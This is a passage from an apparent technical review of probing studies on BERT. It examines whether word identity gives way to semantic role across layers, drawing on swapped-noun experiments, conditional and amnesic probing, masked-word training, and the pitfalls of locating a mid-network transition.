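A probe could still succeed if BERT recorded only roughly how early in the sentence each noun comes. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on scrambled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns was close to chance, while accuracy on prototypical nouns held steady. They conclude that rough position is not enough. This control is less decisive for short clauses, because moving words two places can turn "the chef chopped the onion" into "the chopped onion chef the", which reverses the nouns. BERT was also trained on little scrambled text, and may handle it badly for other reasons.

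### Subject or agent?

These experiments test grammatical role. Each swapped clause needs a subject and a direct object, so nearly all of the clauses are active, and a vector that recorded only "subject" would give the same results as one that recorded "agent". The experiments therefore imply only that, by the upper layers, BERT has used word order to compute information from which one could infer the agent of an active sentence. Distinguishing grammatical role from semantic role requires passive sentences.

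Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used passives for this purpose. They started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly perform the action. They compared each sentence with its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", which changes the syntax but keeps the roles. They also compared it with a swapped version, "the author saved the lawyer", which keeps the syntax but reverses the roles.

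For BERT, the vector of the classification token represented each sentence, with each coordinate standardised first so that a few large ones would not dominate the cosine. In nearly every set of sentences, the original was closer to the swapped version than to the passive. The critical results held across layers, and using the verb's vector or an average over all tokens gave similar results. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the original more similar to the passive than to the swapped version.

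Syntax therefore has more influence than semantic role on the overall similarity of BERT's sentence vectors. But a few directions could encode a role perfectly and still have little effect on a cosine over 768 coordinates. Denning and colleagues tested for this too, using 1,200 sentences in 12 structures, such as "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, and tested it on structures that were not in its training data. They found little evidence of this information in the hidden vectors. However, some of BERT's 144 attention heads captured it well, independently of syntax.

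The classifier may partly explain the negative result, because it worked on the difference between two sentences' vectors. Suppose one coordinate were +1 whenever the man is the giver and −1 whenever the woman is. The difference in that coordinate would be 0 if two sentences had the same giver and +2 or −2 if they did not. No weighted sum with a single cut-off can put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other, so the classifier could fail even though the coordinate records the giver perfectly. How much this matters depends on how the experimenters ordered the sentences in each pair. Some attention heads passed a similar test, so the problem probably did not make success impossible.

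The vectors in this study also represent whole sentences or verbs. A more direct test would probe the vector for "onion" in active and passive sentences, with the nouns in both orders for each voice.

### What a layer adds to the word

Swapping nouns only works for properties that depend on word order. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a more general way to set aside what the word already reveals. Let B be a token's layer-0 vector and h its vector at a later layer. The usual comparison, which they call baselined probing, is

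baselined score = Score(h) − Score(B)

Their alternative gives the probe both vectors at once:

conditional score = Score([B; h]) − Score([B; 0])

Here [B; h] is the list of numbers in B followed by the list in h, and 0 is a list of zeros as long as h. Because the probe always has B, the later layer's score measures only what that layer adds and doesn't fall if the layer has lost some information about the word.

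Suppose that a probe for role is 80% accurate with layer 0 alone, 88% with layer 4 alone, and 82% with layer 10 alone, but 90% with layer 0 together with either of the later layers. The conditional scores are then 10 points for both layers, so layer 10 has kept all the information about role that layer 4 had added. Layer 10 scores lower on its own because it has lost some of the information about the word itself. The baselined scores are 8 points for layer 4 and 2 for layer 10, which makes most of the added information about role seem to disappear between the two layers.

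Hewitt and colleagues found a real case of this in RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and a revised training procedure. Part-of-speech information declines in the later layers by the baselined measure, but the conditional measure shows that only the part supplied by the word itself decays, while the part not available at layer 0 lasts into much higher layers. Using the conditional measure also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the trend for entities or sentiment.

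They also returned to the two contextual layers of ELMo, where Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer's advantage came from easier access to word identity. They measured each score as the reduction, in bits, in the probe's uncertainty about the label. For coarse parts of speech, the baselined scores are 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, and the conditional scores are 0.22 and 0.20. The correction therefore halves the gap between the layers. For dependency labels, the gap shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

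The conditional probing experiments did not test BERT itself or semantic roles. In BERT-base, both semantic roles and word identity become harder to read above layer 7. Conditional probing could show how much of the decline in semantic roles comes from the decline in word identity. If semantic roles behave like dependency labels, the decline in word identity explains part of the decline in roles.

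A conditional score can also credit a layer with information that did not come from context. Hewitt and colleagues use linear probes, and a layer can make a fact about the word easier for a linear probe to extract. If a linear probe could not predict from layer 0 that an onion is a food, and layer 3 had a coordinate for foods, the conditional score would count that fact as information added by layer 3, although the word alone determines it. The swapped sentences do not have this problem.

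### The kind of thing a word refers to

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, asked at which layers BERT's vectors show what kind of thing a word refers to. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". They used Wikipedia text labelled with 34 semantic classes and trained a nonlinear probe for each class at each layer of BERT-base. The test set has 44,250 words and 77,706 word-class combinations, or about 1.8 classes per word, so the word alone often doesn't determine the class. A combination counted as correct if the probe was right in at least half of its sentences.

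Zhao and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 11 and list the input embeddings separately. In the numbering used here, the F1 scores are:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.645 | 0.688 | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.831 |

The largest single gain in the score, 0.043, comes between layers 1 and 2. By layer 5, 65% of the total gain has occurred, and the top two layers together add only 0.003.

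A crude use of context does fairly well on this task. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the input embeddings of all the tokens in the sentence, the probes scored 0.670, higher than they did on BERT's first layer. Averaging discards word order, so this score must come from the word itself and the general topic of the sentence. On layer 12, the probes score 0.16 higher than on the averaged embeddings.

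They also limited how much of the sentence BERT received. When it received only the word itself, the probes did about equally badly at every layer. Passing a word through more layers therefore doesn't by itself make its semantic class easier to read, so the improvement across layers must come from context. This answers the doubt about conditional probing, at least for semantic classes. Most of the benefit of context came from the nearest few words. In "The Azande speak Zande", the probes needed only two words on either side to label "Zande" as a language rather than a people, because "speak" was among them.

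A word can change its semantic role without changing its semantic class. An onion is a food in both "the chef chopped the onion" and "the onion chopped the chef", but its role differs. Neighbouring words often indicate the class regardless of their order, while the roles in these sentences depend on word order. This difference is consistent with most of the information about class appearing in BERT's lower layers, while the roles of non-prototypical nouns become accurate only after the middle layers.

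### Removing a property

All these methods find out what a vector contains. To find out whether BERT uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
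2. Remove from every vector its component along each direction that the classifier uses.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until none does more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.

If the classifier used only the first coordinate, step 2 would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1). Elazar and colleagues then gave the altered last-layer vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any large change to the vectors can make the predictions worse.

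They report that when the original words remain visible in the input, BERT-base predicts about 94% of them correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
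| Entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance for word prediction (rank correlation 0.085). With only six properties, anything below about 0.89 would fail the usual significance test, so this result alone is weak evidence. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing. A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label, yet removing this information does not harm word prediction. They suggest that BERT may use the information in an earlier layer.

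In the table, the more directions the experimenters removed for a property, the more word prediction suffered. The same was true when they masked the word to be predicted. The random control only partly accounts for the differences in the number of directions removed, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to say which property matters most.

They also removed properties from lower layers and let the rest of BERT run on the altered vectors. When the words were visible, removing the 12 parts of speech hurt predictions most at layer 11, with a drop of 41 points, although probes can identify parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early in the network. When the word was masked, removing them did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. The layer where a property is easiest to read can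 therefore be far from the layer where predictions depend on it most.

Later layers can also recover a property after it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers can rebuild the property from what remains or from other tokens.

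### Collateral damage

Removing hundreds of directions from a vector of 768 numbers is likely to remove other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three of the properties and compares INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which is the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of the remaining classes. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property.

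This table shows how many percentage points of word accuracy each method cost, with the cost of removing as many random directions in brackets:

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 85.4 (89.5) | 14.6 (0.1) | 7.3 (0.4) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 79.5 (89.3) | 28.7 (0.3) | 23.2 (0.1) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 21.2 (3.9) | 7.3 (0.1) | 3.9 (0.2) |

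With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those two results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. The result for 45 tags differs from the original study, where random removal did much less damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to chance factors in INLP, which needed to remove more directions in their run.

The other two methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are far smaller. The loss for dependency labels falls from 85 points to 15 or 7. How easily a property can be read still does not track how much BERT uses it. The 12 coarse tags are the easiest of the three properties to read, yet removing them does the least damage. These figures come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say repeated runs gave similar results.

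*Amnesic Probing* states that a procedure must remove the whole property and leave everything else intact, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes how to check both requirements on BERT with separate validation probes. Even with precise methods, leaving everything else intact is difficult when properties occur together in ordinary text. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe gave some weight to features other than the target, even in conditions designed to favour it.

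For semantic roles, this brings back the problem of the chef and the onion. In ordinary sentences, agents are often people, so the direction that separates agents from what they affect will also partly separate people from objects. Removing it would make BERT worse at predicting "chef", and we might wrongly conclude that BERT had been using the role. LEACE would have the same problem, because it removes everything that helps a linear classifier predict the label. One solution would be to find the direction from swapped pairs, where every noun appears once in each role. The contribution of the words themselves would then cancel out of the averages.

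### Readable, added by context, or used

An ordinary probe shows that a word's role is readable at a layer, but that information may come from the word itself. Swapped sentences show that context supplied it, because both versions contain the same words. Conditional probing measures how much a layer adds to what a given probe can read from layer 0, which is mostly what context adds. Only removing the role information tests whether the model uses it, and the test is only as good as the procedure is at isolating that information.

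For BERT, the evidence on grammatical role covers the first two of these. The experiments on dependency labels, which include subject and object, are indirect evidence for the third. There is good evidence that semantic role is readable. The claim that context supplies it is well supported for active sentences but much less so for passives. None of the removal experiments tested semantic role directly.

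None of the designs shows that information about a word's role replaces information about its identity, either. The swapped sentences show that the upper layers can override what a word suggests about its role, but a vector can reflect the new role and still record which word it is. Brunner and colleagues recovered most tokens at layer 12, which suggests that BERT's vectors usually retain the word's identity.

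## How masked-word training shapes the loss and return of word identity

BERT's training rewards it for keeping track of the visible word at each position and checking that word against its context. A small Transformer trained the same way seems to lose token identity in its middle layers and recover it near the top. Later papers have used that finding to explain BERT, but the evidence from BERT itself points mostly to a slow decline in token identity.

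### What the training task rewards

To make a training example, Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens at random. They replace 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random vocabulary item, and leave the other 10% unchanged. At each selected position, BERT has to predict the original token from the last layer's vector there. The loss is −log q, where q is the probability BERT gives to the original token. Positions that weren't selected add nothing to the loss.

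The mask token never appears in the ordinary text BERT later processes. Devlin and colleagues added the random and unchanged tokens to reduce this mismatch. They included the unchanged ones "to bias the representation towards the actual observed word". The input does not mark which visible tokens BERT will have to predict or which are random, so BERT has to keep a useful representation of all of them.

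A short calculation shows how far BERT should rely on a visible word. Suppose that "onion" is visible at a selected position, and that the rest of the sentence gives "onion" a probability of p there. Either the original was "onion" and stayed unchanged, which has a probability of 0.1 × p, or a random replacement happened to be "onion", which has a probability of 0.1 × 1/V if all V vocabulary items are equally likely. The chance that "onion" is the original is therefore about

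p / (p + 1/V)

The uncased version of BERT has a vocabulary of V = 30,522 items. Here p is the probability of the visible word given its context. At a position selected for prediction but not masked, the visible word is the original about 97% of the time if p is 0.001, but only about 3% of the time if p is 0.000001. The word is equally likely to be the original or a random replacement when p equals 1/V, or about 0.00003.

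Always copying the visible word would be wrong at about half of the selected positions that have no mask. Ignoring the visible word would be worse in most cases, since "onion" would get a probability of 0.1% where the correct probability is 97%. If λ is the result of the formula, the best prediction assigns probability λ to the visible word and divides the remaining 1 − λ among all vocabulary items in proportion to their probability given the context. The last layer therefore needs information about both the word and its context.

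This holds even for a word that is probably wrong. When p is one in a million, seeing "onion" still raises its probability to 3%, about 30,000 times its probability from context alone. So the task does not reward BERT for erasing a visible word from its last layer.

Masked-word training encourages BERT to be too cautious about visible words. Only 15 of the 880 visible tokens in the example (1.7%) are random, but among visible tokens the loss counts only those selected for prediction, and half of those are random. The best strategy is therefore to start by giving every visible word a 50% chance of being random, then adjust for context. This fits Elazar and colleagues' finding that BERT-base correctly predicts about 94% of visible words, since a network that simply copied its input would score 100%.

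The same caution applies to sentences like "the onion chopped the chef". If the context gives "onion" a one-in-a-million chance of being the subject, the best prediction puts most of the probability on other words. Such absurd sentences help separate role from identity, but they are also where BERT's output should depend least on the visible word.

### How much the recipe matters

Devlin and colleagues trained models with other mixtures and used the vectors from the last four layers to recognise names. The usual mixture scored 94.9. Using only masks gave the lowest score, 94.0. In that case, the training loss is never computed directly from the last-layer vectors of visible words.

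This is only weak support for the calculation. With 80% masks and 20% random tokens, a visible word at a selected position gives almost no information about the original, so copying it would not help BERT predict the original. Yet BERT trained with that mixture still scored 94.6 on name recognition. The task may not depend much on exact word identity, or the lower three of the four layers may supply it.

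The 15% rate is not critical either. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that models the size of BERT-large did better on two standard benchmarks with a rate of 40%. Even at 80%, models kept 95% of their performance after further training and most of their accuracy on linguistic probes, so evidently linguistic information can be readable without BERT's exact settings.

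### A smaller model that loses the word and recovers it

The calculation applies only to the last layer. A lower layer can lose a word's identity at its position as long as a later layer can recover it. Voita and colleagues point out that each token's vector is used both to predict the output at its own position and to supply information to the vectors at other positions. Most visible tokens are not selected for prediction, so their vectors affect the loss only through the information they supply to other positions.

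To see how the training task changes the vectors, the researchers trained three versions of the same six-layer Transformer. One learned to translate from English, one to predict the next word from left to right, and one to recover masked words with BERT's 80/10/10 mixture. All three used the same data and starting weights, and each vector had 512 numbers. The main results come from 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs. The findings also held for other amounts of data, for English–French and for different starting weights.

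They estimated the mutual information between each layer's vectors and the input token, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a token is equally likely to be "onion" or "carrot", and the vectors fall into two equally large clusters. If one cluster contains only onions and the other only carrots, knowing the cluster gives 1 bit of information about the word. If each cluster is 90% one word and 10% the other, it gives about 0.53 bits, and if both are half and half, it gives none.

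Voita and colleagues collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. At each layer, they sorted these vectors into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token.

Information about the input token fell with depth in the left-to-right model. It also fell in the translation model, but much less sharply. In the masked-word model, it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall "context encoding" and the recovery "token reconstruction".

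They checked the result with nearest neighbours. For each of 100 word types, they took 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens with the most similar embeddings. For "is", these included "are", "was" and "were". They then counted how many of the vectors closest to an occurrence belonged to the same word. The curves looked very similar to those for mutual information.

In both tests the input was ordinary text, so the visible token was also the correct prediction. A rise in information about word identity in the top layers could therefore mean either that the model had recovered its input or that it had predicted the same word. A further experiment distinguished these explanations by using only positions where a random token had replaced the original. At those positions, information about the visible token fell with depth while information about the original rose. The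 word identity that returns in the top layers is therefore probably that of the model's prediction, which on ordinary text is usually the visible word.

Other results from the same model fit this account. The identities of neighbouring words mattered most to a token's vector at layer 2 and less after that. The token's supertag, a label that describes how a word combines with others in the sentence, also mattered less in the higher layers, as the word itself became easier to identify.

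Voita and colleagues also found direct evidence that training with random replacements makes a model rely less on input tokens that may be wrong. They blocked attention to one token in one layer and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked-word model. When they retrained the translation and left-to-right models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. This fits the formula, because a rare word has a low p in most contexts and is therefore more likely to be a replacement.

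### How information can disappear and return

Each layer gets its input only from the layer below, so a whole layer cannot contain more information about the sentence than the one before it. A single position can still gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other positions.

Suppose the first word is equally likely to be "onion" or "carrot", so its identity carries one bit of information. Layer 1 copies that bit to the second position, layer 2 erases it from the first, and layer 3 copies it back. The first position has 1 bit after layer 1, 0 after layer 2 and 1 after layer 3, while the two positions together have 1 bit after every layer.

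The model may also recover a word's identity from context, without a stored copy. In "the recipe needed an onion, so the chef chopped the onion", the first half of the sentence makes the last word easy to guess, so a model that has replaced that word's identity with something more general could still infer it. When training replaces a word with a random one, the model can only recover the original from context, because the original is no longer at that position.

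A third possibility is that the word's identity was in the vectors all along. Suppose each vector has one coordinate for the word, either 1 or −1, and one for the context, either 10 or −10. Sorting these vectors into two clusters would separate the contexts and mix the words, so the measured information about the word would be 0 bits. If a later layer shrank the context coordinate to 0.1 or −0.1, the same clustering would separate the words, and the measured information would rise to 1 bit. A linear probe would identify the word perfectly in both layers.

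Voita and colleagues show that word identity stops dominating the arrangement of the vectors and later dominates it again. A trained probe might still be able to recover the word from the middle layers. The nearest-neighbour check does not rule this out, because it also depends on the distances between vectors.

### Does BERT show the same recovery?

Voita and colleagues' model has half as many layers as BERT-base and was trained without the next-sentence task. Later papers often leave out these differences. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), for instance, presents the fall and return of token identity as an effect of the masked-word objective in general.

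Brunner and colleagues' trained map shows no comparable recovery in BERT-base, most likely because the two studies measure different things. A trained map can filter out large differences that come from context, so its success rate may decline only slightly where clusters show a deep dip. That rate also stays above 90%, which leaves little room for a visible recovery. And because the map's target includes position, a loss of positional information could hide a slight improvement in word identity.

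The untrained lookup also uses distance, yet in BERT-base it becomes steadily less accurate after layer 4. It compares a hidden vector with the input vectors, whereas Voita and colleagues compare vectors within one layer. All the vectors for "onion" could move far from their input vectors and still end up close together.

Depth is a less convincing explanation. The top two of six layers correspond roughly to the top four of BERT-base, so if the pattern scaled with depth, word identity should become easier to recover after layer 8. But the accuracy of Li and Subramani's linear probe for lemmas, which does not have to recover position, kept falling between layers 9 and 12. However, they report only five depths, so they could have missed a brief recovery at layer 10 or 11.

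Some evidence supports such a recovery. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, measured self-similarity in BERT-base for 418 words with a single sense and 418 with several, using ten sentences for each word. Self-similarity declined with depth and then peaked at layer 11. They conclude that this confirms Voita and colleagues' two phases, and that BERT recovers the input token to make its prediction.

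But their score does not subtract the similarity of random words. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this similarity also peaks at layer 11, mostly because of a single coordinate, so the peak in self-similarity could have little to do with word identity. Ethayarajh subtracted a baseline and found that self-similarity falls almost steadily. Garí Soler and Apidianaki also measured the similarity of random words, but used it to compare BERT with its multilingual version, not to test whether the peak was real.

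A more direct test is to apply BERT's own output layer to its intermediate layers. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* reports that the output layer correctly reproduces more than 80% of visible tokens from the intermediate layers of most models tested. This should not work if BERT-base's middle layers had lost the words and later layers had to reconstruct them, so the words must remain there in roughly the form that the output layer uses. BERT-large is an exception, with much lower accuracy, especially in its earlier layers. It also has residual connections, so these alone cannot explain the good results for BERT-base.

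The same paper gives an example from a film review, "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements". The output layer reproduces most of the sentence from layer 1 onwards. It does slightly worse near the top, where "it" becomes "album" at layer 11 and the first part of "bittersweet" becomes "sad" at layer 12. One sentence is weak evidence, but "album" and "sad" look like guesses from context, which the training task rewards when a visible word seems unlikely.

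Fine-tuned models are poor evidence for the effects of masked-word training. Conti and colleagues, whose lookup lost "ashamed" in the top two layers, attribute their model's unusual last layer to its extra training on film reviews. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* found that fine-tuning changes the readings from only the last few layers.

### The role of next-sentence prediction

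Next-sentence prediction might explain why BERT's last layer differs from the last layer of Voita and colleagues' model. In their version of this explanation, Brunner and colleagues assume that BERT learned next-sentence prediction in a separate phase after masked-word training, when the last-layer vectors of ordinary tokens could have drifted.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on masked-word prediction and next-sentence prediction together, adding the two losses. Training therefore shaped the last-layer vectors of ordinary tokens for predicting words throughout.

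Next-sentence prediction could also have added other information to BERT's word vectors. *LMMS Reloaded* describes a 2020 study in which Mickus and colleagues found that this task leads BERT to encode sentence position in its final layer, which distorts similarities between words. Two occurrences of "onion" would then look less alike at layer 12 if one was in the first text and the other in the second. A linear probe could mostly ignore this difference, so the effect would explain changes in cosine-based measures better than it would explain the continued decline in lemma accuracy. Repeating the measurements on RoBERTa, which was trained without next-sentence prediction, would be a good way to test this explanation.

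### What happens at a masked position

The input at a masked position doesn't include the original word, so information about that word can only increase across the layers. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) tracked this increase in BERT-base. They masked each of the 55,590 tokens in a collection of web reviews, one at a time, and gave the vector from each layer to BERT's output layer. They then checked whether the top prediction was the original word, or at least had the same part of speech.

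The share of exact matches rose roughly in a straight line from the lower layers to the top. Matches in part of speech rose faster in the lower layers and then levelled off. Predictions with the right part of speech but the wrong word were most common around layers 5 and 6. Aoyama and Schneider summarise the results with the expected layer, here calculated from the scores of single layers:

| Masked word | Same part of speech | Same word |
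|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3.68 | 5.22 |
| Determiners | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Prepositions | 3.16 | 5.01 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Pronouns | 3.91 | 6.76 |
| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Proper nouns | 6.68 | 8.05 |

If every layer contributed equally, the expected layer would be 6.5. The exact noun tends to emerge later than that, in the upper half of the network. Determiners, which have few alternatives, emerge much earlier than nouns.

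For masked words, BERT first narrows down the kind of word that fits the gap and only later settles on a particular word, which reverses the order in the common account. The results for pronouns suggest that semantic role, which is distinct from part of speech, affects the timing. The expected layer for the exact word is 6.29 for personal pronouns in subject position and 8.08 for those in object position. Aoyama and Schneider suggest that object pronouns more often depend on distant words, but they consider this inconclusive. In one of their examples, "us" becomes the top prediction only at layer 11, although "our" and "we" are nearby.

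*exBERT* (2019) describes a similar progression for one masked verb, "escape". At layer 1, the masked position's vector was most similar to those of punctuation marks and determiners. Some signs that the word was a verb appeared at layer 5 and became clear at layer 6. At the last layer, BERT's predictions included "pass", "see" and "hear".

Most tokens in ordinary text are visible, and BERT can behave differently for them than for masked tokens, so this rise should not be treated as the return of a lost word. Elazar and colleagues found such differences when they removed linguistic properties from BERT's layers, and they call for a clearer distinction between masked and unmasked inputs. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in newer models, which generate text by gradually filling in masks.

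The steady rise in exact matches may also make BERT's predictions seem to form later than they do. Training fits the output layer only to layer 12, and Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge that a low score in an earlier layer doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge is absent. In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), applying the output layer directly to masked positions in BERT's early layers gave a precision close to zero, but first using a learned linear map from those layers to the last one gave better results. Some of the information needed to predict the word is therefore present before the output layer can use it.

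## Whether the change happens in the middle of the network

The third claim in the common account is that most of the change from word to role happens near the middle of BERT. Papers that make this claim rarely define what counts as a transition, and studies of layers compare different things. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that some compare the labels a probe can predict, while others compare the similarity of two layers' vectors, blocks of neighbouring layers, or the geometry of the vectors. A "transition in the middle" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

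### Crossing, steep change or average

The transition can be defined as the layer where a measure of word identity, which falls with depth, crosses a measure of semantic role, which rises. This only makes sense if the scale means the same thing for both measures. Both could be measured in bits of information, but a token's identity can carry about 15 bits and a role label only about 6, so the curves could cross only if BERT had lost much of the information about the word.

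A change in the middle of the network can also mean that one curve rises or falls mostly within a few layers near relative depth 0.5. To show this, researchers need scores from every layer in that region. The score changes between adjacent layers there must be larger than those elsewhere in the network, and larger than the differences between runs with different random seeds.

The claim that the change happens in the middle of the network can also mean that an average layer, such as the expected layer or the centre of gravity, is near the centre. If half of a probe's improvement comes at layer 1 of BERT-base and half at layer 11, the expected layer is 6, even though the probe doesn't improve at that layer. An average near the centre is therefore evidence of a middle transition only if the improvements cluster around it.

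A curve is flattest at its peak, so a peak in the middle layers doesn't show a transition there, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of one. If semantic roles become easier to read up to layer 7 and harder afterwards, the changes lie on either side of layer 7.

### Curves that cross because of rescaling

Identity and role scores often have different ranges, so it is tempting to rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 before plotting them together. These invented scores for a four-layer network show what can go wrong:

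| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Role | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Identity, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Role, rescaled | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The original curves never cross, because the lowest identity score (0.93) is above the highest role score (0.90). The rescaled curves cross between layers 1 and 2, at about layer 1.4 if we draw straight lines between the points.

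After rescaling, a curve that falls from its maximum to its minimum starts at 1 and ends at 0, and a curve that rises from its minimum to its maximum starts at 0 and ends at 1, so the two must cross. They would cross even if identity had fallen only from 1.00 to 0.99 before rescaling.

The position of the crossing also depends on the endpoints. Some studies start at layer 1. If we leave out layer 0 and rescale again, the crossing moves from about layer 1.4 to layer 1.9. If we keep layer 0 but identity drops to 0.60 at layer 4, the rescaled curves cross between layers 2 and 3, although the scores at those layers are the same as before. This matters for BERT because its last layer often behaves unusually. If we rescale from chance to a perfect score, taking chance as 0.50 for role and about 0 for identity, the original curves do not cross.

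We can look for a crossing in real results for BERT-base by comparing Li and Subramani's lemma accuracy with Fayyaz and colleagues' compression of semantic role labels. Accuracy is a percentage and compression is a ratio, so we have to rescale the curves first. They then cross between layers 3 and 4 with the linear lemma probe and between layers 4 and 5 with the nonlinear one, at relative depths of about 0.30 and 0.37. This method always produces a crossing, but here the crossing falls before the middle of the network with either probe, and changing the probe moves it by most of a layer.

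### A steady change that looks sudden

Accuracy can make a steady change look steep. A probe for grammatical role gives each noun a score for "subject" and a score for "object". The margin is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. The probe is right whenever the margin is above 0, so accuracy doesn't measure how large the margin is.

Suppose the average margin rises steadily over five layers, from −2 to −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the margins of individual nouns follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy will be about 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. The average margin grows by the same amount at each step, but accuracy rises by 14 points in the first and last steps and by 34 points in each of the two middle ones. Accuracy rises fastest where the average margin crosses zero, the threshold between wrong and right.

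Papadimitriou and colleagues' non-prototypical nouns are a likely case of this, because accuracy on them starts at zero by definition and has to cross the threshold as it rises. The results show in which layers BERT's vectors come to favour the correct role, but not that most of the computation that identifies the role happens there. Plotting the average margin by layer would help to distinguish the two.

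When a score is close to its maximum, as it is for Brunner and colleagues' trained map, a large change in the vectors may barely affect accuracy.

### Where the changes fall

This table places the main results on a common scale of relative depth. It includes measures of word identity, context and role, because a transition in any of them could support the third claim.

| Study | Measure | Model | Where the main change falls | Relative depth | Gradual? |
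|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | Tokens recovered by a trained map | BERT-base | Small loss by layer 12 | No clear location | Yes |
| Brunner and colleagues | Tokens recovered by an untrained lookup | BERT-base | After layer 4 | 0.33–1 | Yes |
| Brunner and colleagues | Input token's share of influence | BERT-base | Layer 1 | 0–0.08 | No, steep and then gradual |
| Li and Subramani | Lemma accuracy, linear probe | BERT-base | Throughout | 0–1 | Yes |
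| Ethayarajh | Adjusted self-similarity | BERT-base | Throughout | 0–1 | Yes |
| Tenney and colleagues | Score gained from each added layer | BERT-large | Layers 1–7 for many tasks | 0.04–0.29 | Yes |
| Tenney and colleagues | Mixing weights | BERT-large | Largest in layers 9–20 for many tasks | 0.38–0.83 | A broad peak |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Compression of semantic role labels | BERT-base | 75% of the rise by layer 4 | 0–0.33 | Yes |
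| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Grammatical role of non-prototypical nouns | BERT-base | First half | 0–0.5 | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Semantic class | BERT-base | 65% of the gain by layer 5 | 0.08–0.42 | Yes |
| Voita and colleagues | Mutual information with the input token | Six-layer masked-word model | Recovery in the top two layers | 0.83–1 | Falls, then rises |
| Aoyama and Schneider | Exact word at a masked position | BERT-base | Throughout | 0–1 | Yes |

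None of these results shows a steep change near relative depth 0.5. The steepest change is at the first layer, in the input token's share of influence. The measures of role and semantic class improve mostly in the lower half of the network, while the losses of word identity begin below the middle or continue through the last layer.

The lemma results allow a more exact check because they come at equal intervals of depth. If BERT-base lost lemma information evenly, each quarter of the network would account for 25% of the total loss. With the linear probe, the shares are 24%, 31%, 29% and 16%, so the middle half accounts for 60% of the loss, only slightly more than the 50% expected from an even loss. With the nonlinear probe, the shares are 6%, 29%, 32% and 32%, so the loss is small in the first quarter and nearly constant after that.

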